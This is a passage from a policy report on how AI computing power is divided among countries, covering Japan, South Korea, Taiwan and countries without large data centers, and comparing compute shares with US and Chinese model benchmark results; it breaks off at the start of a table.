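American companies have promised far more money than the Japanese government. In 2024 Amazon said it would spend 2.26 trillion yen (about $15 billion) on its Japanese cloud by 2027, Oracle $8 billion over ten years, and Microsoft $2.9 billion over two. Much of this $26 billion will pay for ordinary cloud servers, but even a tenth of it would be more than three times the yen subsidies. Japan's share of the world's AI computing power will therefore probably grow faster by location than by owner. Japanese banks, manufacturers and public agencies are likely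 to be large users of these sites, so the share used by Japan could grow too.

SoftBank's largest commitment to AI computing is in the United States, where it is one of the main backers of OpenAI's Stargate project. As with the Gulf funds, this brings Japan investment income and some influence, but few chips.

### South Korea

South Korea's government decided in 2025 to buy AI chips directly. It budgeted 1.46 trillion won, about $1.05 billion, and chose three domestic cloud companies to install and run 13,136 GPUs:

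| Company | GPUs | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200s | 19,100 |
| Kakao | 2,424 B200s | 6,100 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200s | 3,100 |

The intended users are universities, startups and the companies in a national program to develop Korean models. The government also plans a National AI Computing Center at Haenam, in the southwest, with a consortium led by Samsung's IT services company. The center should have 15,000 GPUs by 2028.

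Phillips-Robins and colleagues said in June 2026 that South Korea had no major publicly known operational concentration of AI chips. That is reasonable if "major" means tens of thousands of H100-equivalents at one site. Even if NHN's allocation, the largest of the three, were all in one building, it would have less than half the compute of Microsoft's small SAT14 site and under 3% of New Carlisle's. Known company clusters were smaller still. For example, the one SK Telecom opened in August 2025 had just over 1,000 B200s.

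Voronoi ranks South Korea fourth in the world in 2025, probably because it counted a planned data center. It lists about 5.1 million H100-equivalents and just over 20,000 chips. That would be 255 H100-equivalents per chip, when even Nvidia's Vera Rubin has only about seven. In February 2025, a little-known investment group announced a plan for a three-gigawatt data center in the country's southwest. At 1,700 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that gives exactly 5.1 million. The chip count is closer to what the country had.

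The agreement with Nvidia came in October 2025, during a summit in the Korean city of Gyeongju. It covers more than 260,000 GPUs:

| Buyer | GPUs | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Government | over 50,000 | Public computing center and domestic clouds |
| Samsung | over 50,000 | Chip design and manufacturing |
| SK Group | over 50,000 | Chip manufacturing and a cloud for industry |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving cars, robots and factories |
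| Naver | over 60,000 | AI models and cloud services |

All the buyers are Korean, so the chips would raise South Korea's share by owner, and also its share by location if the companies install them at home. The buyers would use most of the chips themselves, whereas a public cloud rents its chips to customers. The agreement is a plan for purchases over several years, up to 2030 in some accounts, and its effect on national shares depends heavily on when the chips arrive. If all the chips arrived by January 2028, they would make up 0.5% of the world total as GB300s or 1.5% as Vera Rubins. The same Vera Rubins would make up about 0.25% of the total in January 2030 if the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

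Foreign companies have also made plans with SK and Samsung. In June 2025, Amazon and SK announced a data center in Ulsan of about 100 megawatts, with around 60,000 GPUs. The first part should open in late 2027 and the rest by 2029. If each GPU is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the site would hold the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s, or 0.05% of the roughly 310 million that the world could have by the start of 2029. Amazon will supply the cloud services, so much of the site will count as American by operator and probably by owner.

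In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with both Korean groups for two data centers in Korea, initially of about 20 megawatts each, and for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month for its projects elsewhere. OpenAI would be the main user of the data centers. Their combined 40 megawatts is about 2% of the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so the memory matters far more to OpenAI than the data centers do.

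### Taiwan

Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes about 90% of leading-edge AI chips, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing by the business data company WireScreen. South Korea makes about 6% and the United States 3%. TSMC makes the chips to order for companies such as Nvidia, whose customers install them wherever they have data centers. Almost all the chips therefore leave Taiwan, and making them gives Taiwan no claim on their later use.

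Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, and data-processing machines made up 33.5% of that (Chatterjee, 2026, *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*). This is about $192 billion. The insurer Allianz Trade estimates that the whole world exported $3.8 trillion of AI-related goods in 2025 (Cueto, 2026, *US AI imports surge, report finds*). AI hardware also lifted Taiwan above mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States, according to *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (Thailand Business News, 2026).

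At the rough rate of 61,000 H100-equivalents per billion dollars calculated earlier for American server imports, the $192 billion in exports would correspond to about 12 million H100-equivalents. Taiwan's known AI clusters have a few tens of thousands. The 12 million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the exports include ordinary computers, but even with a large error it would be far more than the known clusters have.

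Electricity is the main physical limit on hosting more AI computing power in Taiwan. Its grid is not connected to any other country's, it imports nearly all its fuel, and its last nuclear reactor closed in May 2025. In 2024 the state utility, Taipower, stopped approving data centers above five megawatts in the north, including Taipei and Taoyuan. One gigawatt of servers would use about 7 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 2.5% of Taiwan's electricity.

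TSMC already uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and there is an economic case for giving it priority over data centers. It earned about $90 billion in 2024, or more than $3,000 per megawatt-hour it used, compared with about $2,700 for the data center in the Carnegie model. A Taiwanese data center would also send much of its revenue to Nvidia, while a chip factory brings in revenue from abroad.

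The risk of a blockade or war probably discourages some owners as well, since either could cut Taiwan off from fuel and from the undersea cables that connect its data centers to foreign customers. The same risk gives the government a reason to keep some compute at home, because Taiwan might not be able to reach rented chips abroad in a crisis.

Taiwan's public effort is small so far. The National Center for High-performance Computing chose a system with just over 1,700 Nvidia H200 chips and about 150 newer ones, for researchers, public bodies and startups. It would be about a third the size of Japan's ABCI 3.0.

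Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of the world's AI servers, has the largest private project. In May 2025 it announced plans with Nvidia and the government for a data center with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. Foxconn would own and run it, and TSMC's researchers would be among the users. The data center would start at 20 megawatts and could grow to 100. Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said it would need several locations because of the power supply. In November 2025 the company said the first site would have 27 megawatts, cost $1.4 billion and be ready by mid-2026. With current Nvidia chips, that site could hold up to about 35,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.1% of the world total at that date.

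American hyperscalers also operate in Taiwan. Google has run a data center in Changhua County since 2013. Amazon opened a cloud region in Taipei in June 2025 and promised to invest more than $5 billion in Taiwan. Neither company says how many AI chips it has there.

### Four strategies

Each country combines several approaches, and these affect different shares of world compute:

| Strategy | Main examples | Shares it raises most directly |
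|---|---|---|
| Subsidised access | IndiaAI Mission | User |
| Domestic champions | Sakura and SoftBank, Naver, Foxconn | Site, owner and operator |
| Attracting foreign owners | Google at Visakhapatnam, Amazon in Ulsan | Site |
| Leverage through chips and memory | TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix | None |

A rough comparison of India and South Korea suggests that renting chips for public use is cheaper for the state than buying them when demand is strong. South Korea paid about $37,000 per H100-equivalent, before electricity and later upkeep. India's five-year rental contracts would cost about $55,000 for each chip of average price, including running costs, but the government would recover more than half of that if users rented the chips every hour. Buying leaves the state with chips it can reassign later, though they will be several years old by then.

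Supporting domestic companies gives a country more control over its computing power. A Korean university that uses Naver's chips, for example, depends on an operator without an American parent company, although American export controls still apply to the chips. None of the four countries is among the five whose buyers have needed a license for advanced AI chips since November 2026, which gives their companies an advantage over those in Malaysia. But this strategy is limited in scale, and Japan's subsidies would have to be many times larger to match what Amazon alone plans to spend there.

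Foreign owners can add compute much faster, and they take the financial risk. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects outside the United States, China and Europe, including nine gigawatts in India and South Korea. If all nine gigawatts opened by 2030, they would be about 3% of the world total its forecast implies. Europe 2031 warns that such projects are more likely to go unfinished than American or European ones. The host country would also gain little control over how the chips are used, as Malaysia has found with its American and Chinese tenants.

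Taiwan and South Korea have influence that national shares of compute don't measure. Nearly every large buildout depends on TSMC's factories, and SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI compute could fall from less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Japan's strength is more spread out. Liu and Turobov find Japanese companies in many layers of the AI supply chain but with few positions in each, and Japanese policy documents pay particular attention to chipmaking equipment.

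This influence is hard to use. The American foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips and memory made with American technology, so the United States decides many of the cases where Taiwan or South Korea might want to refuse a sale. A wider refusal would also hurt the exporters' own economies, since data-processing machines alone are a third of Taiwan's exports. It would stop only new chips, as American export controls do.

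Bargaining over supply is more practical than threatening to stop it. The clearest example is South Korea's agreements with OpenAI, which combine memory orders with two local data centers. South Korea's importance as a memory supplier may also have helped it get Nvidia's promise of 260,000 GPUs while many buyers were waiting. Taiwan is in a weaker position to ask for data centers in return for chips, because it would first have to find the electricity to run them.

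## Countries without large AI data centers

More than 160 countries have no AI chips that customers can rent from a major public cloud, and nearly every country lacks a site large enough to train a current frontier model. Researchers call the gap between countries with and without AI chips the compute divide. The number of countries left out depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Date | Countries that meet it | Countries left out |
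|---|---|---|---|
| Any region of a major public cloud | October 2023 | 39 | 156 |
| AI chips for rent in a public cloud | October 2023 | 30 | 165 |
| AI chips for rent in a public cloud | 2025 | 33 | 162 |
| Chips for rent that are fit for training | October 2023 | 17 | 178 |
| Chips for rent that are fit for training | 2025 | 24 | 171 |
| One site with 100,000 H100-equivalents | late 2026 | 1 or 2 | 193 or 194 |

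The last column is based on a total of 195, which includes the 193 United Nations members plus Taiwan and Hong Kong, both listed separately in the 2023 count. The cloud figures come from the Oxford researchers' censuses.

The last row is a rough estimate based on the size of the largest AI systems in 2025. The United States has several sites above that level. China's Horinger site is about one-fourteenth the size of Colossus 2, so it reaches that level only if Colossus 2 holds at least 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The United Arab Emirates will reach it when the first phase of Stargate UAE opens. The European and Malaysian sites with published chip counts are smaller or unfinished.

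This threshold rises as frontier models grow. DeepSeek's V3, a leading model at the end of 2024, took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. A cluster of 2,000 such chips could do the same work in about two months:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 24 = 58 days

South Africa now has a site of roughly that size, which might have counted as large in 2024 but is far below the 2026 standard.

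### The Oxford maps

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), drew the first map of the divide. They went through the 187 cloud regions that six American and Chinese providers had in October 2023, and recorded which Nvidia chips a customer could rent in each. They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer:

- "Compute North": 17 countries with the A100 or H100, which suit training
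- "Compute South": 13 countries with only the older V100, which is more useful for running models
- "Compute Desert": all other countries, including nine with cloud regions but no GPUs in them

The groups don't closely match countries' wealth. Switzerland and Taiwan were in the South with Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, while Norway and Spain were in the Desert. China had more regions with GPUs than the United States (27 to 22), but none with H100s. Eight of the world's nine H100 regions were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

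A country needed only one region with one suitable type of chip to count as North. Experts interviewed for the study thought that American regions probably had more chips of any given type, and that some regions had too few to train large models in a reasonable time. The map therefore probably understates the divide. It also omits Google's TPUs.

The 2025 follow-up found more countries with training chips, though some of the increase may come from its wider coverage of providers. In South America, the number of countries appears to have fallen. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023, but ITPro reports that the 2025 census found AI chips in only one South American country, Brazil. Providers may have withdrawn the old chips, or the researchers may have counted differently.

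The OECD now updates the map automatically by querying seven providers' systems. It divides chips into four tiers and considers the V100 suitable for adjusting a finished model but not for training one from scratch. The A100, from 2020, is still in the top tier alongside Nvidia's B300, which is about eight times as fast. The update doesn't yet include Huawei, so it may miss chips in countries that rely on Chinese clouds.

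These counts all exclude public supercomputers. Stanford HAI reports that by 2025 Europe and Central Asia had 44 state-backed AI supercomputers, Latin America and the Caribbean had eight, the Middle East and North Africa had three, and South Asia had two. It gives no figure for sub-Saharan Africa. These machines don't fully replace cloud services, because many are open only to approved researchers.

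### Chips in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia

Most of the known projects are small or unfinished. In the table, each recent Nvidia chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, and entries with an unknown chip model show a range.

| Project | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | over 2,000 | 2,000–5,000 | Running and full |
| Stratos Lab, South Africa | over 400 B300s | about 1,000 | Announced August 2026 |
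| Cassava, five African countries | 12,000 | 12,000–30,000 | Planned, including Cape Town |
| Cassava's ambition for 2030 | 40,000 | 100,000–290,000 | Depends on demand |
| Casablanca, Morocco | 500 megawatts | up to 1.1 million | Planned |
| University of Tarapacá, Chile | 96 H200s | 96 | Planned in 2025 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | over 7,000 B200s | 17,500 | Under consideration |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Planned |

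Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, has the best-documented AI cluster in Africa. Bannier (2026), in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*, reports that Cassava's sites filled sooner than the company expected. It has room for another 20 megawatts in Johannesburg, enough for about 8,000 chips at the ratio of chips to megawatts that its data center chief gave for the 2030 plan.

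Cassava's plan for 12,000 GPUs would cost $720 million, according to New Zimbabwe's *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026). That is $60,000 per chip, about what the servers alone would cost at Epoch AI's typical rate. Cassava is seeking as much as $1 billion from American and Middle Eastern investors, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Popa's *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (2026). At $60,000 each, that would buy at most about 17,000 chips.

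Bloomberg also puts Africa's share of the world's AI data centers at less than 1%. Africa's share of the chips is probably much lower. The two South African clusters in the table are about 0.01% of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide at the end of 2026. This excludes any chips that American cloud companies keep there. Even 40,000 GPUs would be only 0.01–0.04% of the world total at the start of 2030 if the total kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

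The Stratos Lab project shows how headline figures can mislead. *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026) reports a capacity of 7.2 exaflops. That would equal about 3,600 H100s if it were measured in 8-bit operations, but the figure almost certainly refers to 4-bit operations, since 400 B300s equal only about 1,000 H100s.

Cassava and Vodafone opened Egypt's first AI factory in September 2026 to rent GPUs to public bodies and companies (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). Egypt therefore has AI chips for rent, although the Oxford census of large clouds found none there. A 500-megawatt site planned near Casablanca (Whitehead, 2026, *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects*) would be far larger than any other African project.

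In Latin America, Brazil has 87.7% of the GPUs and 92% of the computing capacity among 20 countries, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026), a report on a regional AI index by the UN's economic commission for the region and Chile's national AI center, CENIA. Germany has 29 times Brazil's capacity. The other 19 countries share the remaining 8%, so Germany has more than 300 times as much as all of them together:

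29 × 92 ÷ 8 ≈ 334

Argentina leads the region in computing with general-purpose processors, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026*, but these processors are a poor substitute for GPUs in AI work.

Southeast Asia is the most uneven of the three regions. In the 2023 census, only Singapore had training chips. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had V100s, the Philippines had a cloud region without GPUs, and the region's other six countries had no cloud regions. Malaysia has since become a major host of AI data centers, but largely for foreign tenants such as ByteDance, whose reserved clusters are of little use to Malaysian universities.

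### What a country loses

Renting computing power abroad can cost more or force people to schedule their work around other customers. The Decoder describes two Kenyan startups, Qhala and Amini, that work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then. A local data center wouldn't necessarily charge less, according to the World Bank's cost model.

Delay is a minor problem for chatbots but a larger one for training, because the training data must first reach the chips. Sending 100 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days.

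Customers usually pay foreign cloud providers in dollars, so their costs rise when the local currency falls. In Nigeria, an hour of GPU time priced at $2 cost about 920 naira in early June 2023 and about 3,000 at the end of 2024. A local data center reduces this risk only partly, because its operator also has to buy chips in dollars.

Data laws can make renting computing power abroad difficult or illegal. Stanford HAI reports that by 2024 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures that require or encourage keeping data within the country, more than Europe and Central Asia. A hospital that can't send its records abroad and has no access to AI chips in its own country may be unable to train a model on them.

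Foreign law can also interrupt access. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) reports that on 13 June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to restrict two of its best models to American citizens, and that Anthropic withdrew them worldwide instead. Local chips could have kept open-weight models running, but not these two, because only Anthropic had their weights. Cassava Technologies has offered Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models from its own sites since October 2026, according to its *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*.

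Researchers in countries without large AI data centers probably lose the most. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist in Córdoba, Argentina, works with outdated chips in a converted classroom. An older project description by the Oxford Internet Institute lists only seven places where Amazon offered its A100 servers, all in the United States, Europe and East Asia. To use these servers, researchers elsewhere had to send their data to one of those places.

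The effect on bargaining power is harder to measure. Lehdonvirta has compared countries rich in computing power to oil producers. A host government can, for example, require checks on developers before they use a data center on its territory. But a country has limited control over the foreign-owned chips it hosts, so it gets much less influence from them than an oil producer gets from oil.

### Using models from abroad

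Most AI users don't need a data center in their own country. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Since only 33 countries had AI chips in the large public clouds in 2025, well over 100 countries probably depend mainly on chips abroad. CSET argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty.

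In the Brookings report *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals to applications, and that governments that try may pay for systems nobody uses. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government identifies its most dangerous dependencies, uses several suppliers and ensures it can move its systems between them. Brookings receives money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would gain if more countries rented computing power. But the weak demand for India's subsidised chips supports the warning about waste.

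Evidence from Latin America also suggests that a lack of local chips isn't the main obstacle for ordinary users. Only 6.8% of small companies there use AI, according to El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026), even though they could reach foreign models over the internet. The regional index lists the price of paid AI tools as a barrier, and a domestic data center wouldn't necessarily lower that price.

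Cape Town's data center is full, which shows demand for local computing, but only for about 2,000 GPUs rather than hundreds of thousands. Using foreign models makes the most sense for offices and small businesses. It makes less sense for researchers who need to train models and for governments that need some service to continue if a foreign supplier withdraws.

### Remedies so far

Small local sites have delivered the most usable chips. Cassava announced its partnership with Nvidia in March 2025, and 20 months later Cape Town alone had about 2,000 of the planned 12,000 GPUs. Governments announced more AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Such sites still depend on foreign suppliers. Brazil is dividing its new AI supercomputer projects between China and the United States, according to La República's *Brasil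 crea iniciativa de supercomputadoras con IA* (2026). This protects it against losing either supplier, but advanced American chips for a Brazilian-owned site have needed an export license since November 2026.

Regional pooling has worked in Europe, where EuroHPC has bought 12 supercomputers. García-Herrero and Dutta propose pooling for other groups of countries too. They expect it to keep critical services running long enough to negotiate, but not to end dependence on the United States and China. This is more realistic than trying to match the two powers, but it still requires money. In Latin America, only Brazil and Colombia have budgets to carry out their national AI strategies, El Español reports.

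Latin American institutions have so far pooled data and expertise more successfully than chips. CENIA led dozens of them in building Latam-GPT, an open language model for the region, and trained the first version on Amazon's cloud. The EU is giving €3 million to a network that links European and Latin American supercomputers, according to ABC Color's *UE y Latinoamérica conectan sus recursos de supercomputación para impulsar la IA* (2026). That would buy about 60 current Nvidia chips if it all went to servers, so the network's value lies in access to existing machines.

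Donated or subsidised computing time is cheaper for a government than building a data center, and it can start sooner. It suits students and small experiments, but grants rarely cover training a large model. The 50,000 chip-hours that a European company can get through the EU's fast lane are less than 2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. A grant can also end when the donor's priorities change.

Guaranteed access agreements would reserve computing power abroad and protect it from interruption. The nearest working example is Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where a 2017 agreement gives Estonian government servers legal protection similar to an embassy's. The servers store copies of state data and don't provide AI computing power. In 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a law that would let foreign governments keep data centers in the country under their own laws. A data embassy with AI chips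 could suit a country with too little electricity for its own site, but the host's promise wouldn't bind the United States, which could still refuse to license replacement chips.

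## Whether a country's share predicts its AI capability

The United States and China have the most AI compute and make the best AI models, in that order. Beyond this ranking, national shares predict little. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, yet Chinese models trail American ones by only months. The view that a country's share determines its AI capability depends on three premises:

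1. A larger national share gives the country's leading developers more compute.
2. More compute gives a developer better models.
3. The government can direct the compute on its soil or owned by its companies, or at least rely on having it.

### Eight countries and their best models

The table compares shares with scores on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models on office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The scores are from 27 October 2026. For India, Japan and South Korea, the shares cover only clusters with public chip counts.

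| Country | Site share | Owner share | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 79–86% | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| China | about 10% | about 8%, with smuggled chips | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| France | under 5% | probably under 2% | at most 32 if open-weight |
| United Kingdom | probably under 1% | probably under 2% | at most 32 if open-weight |
| India | 0.1% or more | 0.1% or more | at most 32 if open-weight |
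| Japan | 0.1% or more | 0.1% or more | at most 32 if open-weight |
| South Korea | 0.1% or more | 0.1% or more | at most 32 if open-weight |
| United Arab Emirates | under 0.1% | near 0% | at most 32 if open-weight |

The limit of 32 is an inference from the scores of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Both scored 32 and led the open-weight models already released, according to 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* ("Intelligence Index v5 goes live"), so an open-weight model from another country scored no higher. A closed model from another country could have reached 50, the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which came just behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

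If model quality had nothing to do with compute, the two countries with the most compute would take the top two places in the same order only once in 56 times (8 × 7). So the match is probably not luck. But it doesn't show that compute is the cause, because the United States and China also have the world's two largest economies and many AI researchers. The table also has exact scores for only two countries, which is too few to tell how much a larger share improves a model.

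Even the ranking could change depending on how Google DeepMind's models are classified. Epoch AI's database lists them as both American and British. If Gemini counted as British, the United Kingdom would score 50, above China, even though it hosts less than 1% of the world's compute.

In 2025, France had more capable AI than its share of computing power would predict. Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2025, about the same as an Anthropic model from October 2024. France was then at least six months behind the frontier, close to China's average lag.

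The Emirates are an outlier for a different reason. Stargate UAE will raise their site share but won't improve Emirati models, because OpenAI will use the chips. For the Emirates, as for Malaysia, site share measures how successful the country is at hosting data centers.

### How national compute is divided among developers

A developer's share of the world's compute is its country's share multiplied by the fraction of the country's compute that the developer gets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute, all American, together probably had less than half of it.

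The same companies own much of the rest but use it for other work. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business. In mid-2025, Meta split its compute roughly evenly between frontier AI and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI rented, but its AI lab probably had less available than OpenAI did.

A country with a small share could compensate by giving most of its chips to one developer. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to a scenario about the next few years of AI, works through this possibility. It puts China's share at 15% in 2024, of which DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world total. In the scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its compute into one national project:

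15% × ⅔ = 10% of the world's compute

The leading American developer would have 15–20%, so China would still be behind, but by a factor of two instead of five.

China's share now seems to be about 10%, so the same concentration would give a single project less than 7%. Even a project with every AI chip in China would only match the low end of OpenAI's range. Concentration can make up for a moderate difference in national share, but not for one this large. China also shows little sign of concentrating its chips in one project, since Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek were all still releasing rival models in autumn 2026.

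American compute is becoming more concentrated without any such plan. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, as in an illustration by Epoch AI, their share will double in two and a half years. The Institute for Progress already expects China's five largest developers to have a tenth as much compute as the leading American ones. Growing concentration in the United States could widen that gap even if neither country's share changed.

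Developers also rent chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. China's site share leaves out those chips, which may be the most important ones for its best models. The first premise therefore holds fairly well for user share, less well for owner share, and poorly for site share.

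### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

Published estimates of China's lag range from a few weeks to more than a year:

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Stanford HAI | March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's tests | 8 months |
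| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 on DeepSeek's choice of tests | 2 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | about 3% |
| Artificial Analysis | October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 12 points, or 21% |
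| Arena | November 2026 | Users' votes | 39 points, or 2.6% |

Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The Stanford and Bloomberg figures come from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Bloomberg put the gap at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May.

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing center, chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. DeepSeek V4 came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests, scoring 90% against 96% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 44% against 78% on a private programming test. Developers can tune a model to tests they know, and some of the questions from those tests may end up in its training data.

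Artificial Analysis changed its index in October so that 60% of it uses private questions or answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, grew from 3 points to 12, though the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks. Even in the new version, China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on one new coding test, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, 杨 reports.

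The units matter too. On Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The top American model had 1,527 points in the third week of November and the top Chinese one 1,488, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. On this kind of scale, a lead of *d* points means that users should prefer the leader with this probability:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d* ÷ 400))

For 39 points that is about 56%, so users would hardly notice the difference. A percentage gap means very little on a scale with an arbitrary starting point.

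CAISI's scale uses similar mathematics to measure how well models solve tasks. It assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and a model's chance of success depends on the difference between them. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point difference means the American model's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. Users' votes and CAISI's tests can both be right, since most people ask a chatbot for things that either model does well.

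scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analysis by a pseudonymous commentator, shows how far two indexes can disagree about one model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it was close to the top of Artificial Analysis' index. That index then gave 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each test's difficulty from the results instead of using fixed weights, and Kimi K3 had done worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on hard mathematics.

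Reactions to Kimi K3 depended on which results people looked at. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best American models at building web pages. A fellow at the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind in hacking. The strongest American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

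The gap in months also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The backward gap is the age of the American model that the best Chinese one now equals, while the forward gap is the time China will need to equal today's best American model. Using trend lines, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after a few partners got access to it in April 2026. This forward gap is about twice the backward one. Most estimates also compare only public releases, so they miss whatever American developers keep to themselves.

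The best-supported range for the backward gap in mid-2026 is four to eight months on broad tests that developers can't easily prepare for. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an OpenAI model from the previous December, a gap of about six months.

### From compute to better models

Readers can compare Epoch AI's index with its estimates of the computing used to train each model. Ten points on the index is roughly a year of progress at the pace from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

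| Model | Country | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | United States | 21 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | United States | 33 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | United States | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | United States | 66 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | United States | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | China | 4.8 | 145.3 |
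| Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | China | 15 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | China | 4.2 | 145.1 |

The American models from 2025 generally used more compute, and the best of them scored higher than any Chinese model here. But models that used more compute did not always score higher. Grok 4 used almost eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower. Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth as much as GPT-5 and came within five points of it. Thanks to better methods and data, Kimi K2 Thinking also scored 19 points above GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI considers its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

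Adding up such estimates by nationality is even riskier. American models account for 96% of the 2025 training compute in the table, but without Grok 4 they would account for 81%. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* does the same sum for Epoch AI's whole database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute. That sum excludes models without an estimate, which include most of the leading American models since 2025.

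Comparing only American developers removes differences between countries, but the results are mixed. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and possibly less than Google DeepMind, but its best model ranked first on Artificial Analysis' October index. On Arena in November, Google's models ranked first, second and third, Meta's ranked fourth, and Anthropic's best ranked seventh. Among companies with roughly similar amounts of compute, rankings seem to depend more on which test is used than on which company has more compute.

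A larger difference should have a clearer effect, and it is possible to estimate how large. Suppose that capability depends only on training compute, and that Chinese developers have a fixed fraction of what American ones have. The lag is then the time that American developers needed to grow by that factor:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Frontier training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. With 4.5-fold growth and a ratio of 7 to 1, the lag would be more than 15 months, about twice the highest recent estimate. Methods improve as well, though. If better methods triple what each chip can achieve every year, and spread to China at once, the yearly growth to use is 4.5 × 3 = 13.5:

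| US-China compute ratio | Lag from compute alone | Lag with shared progress in methods |
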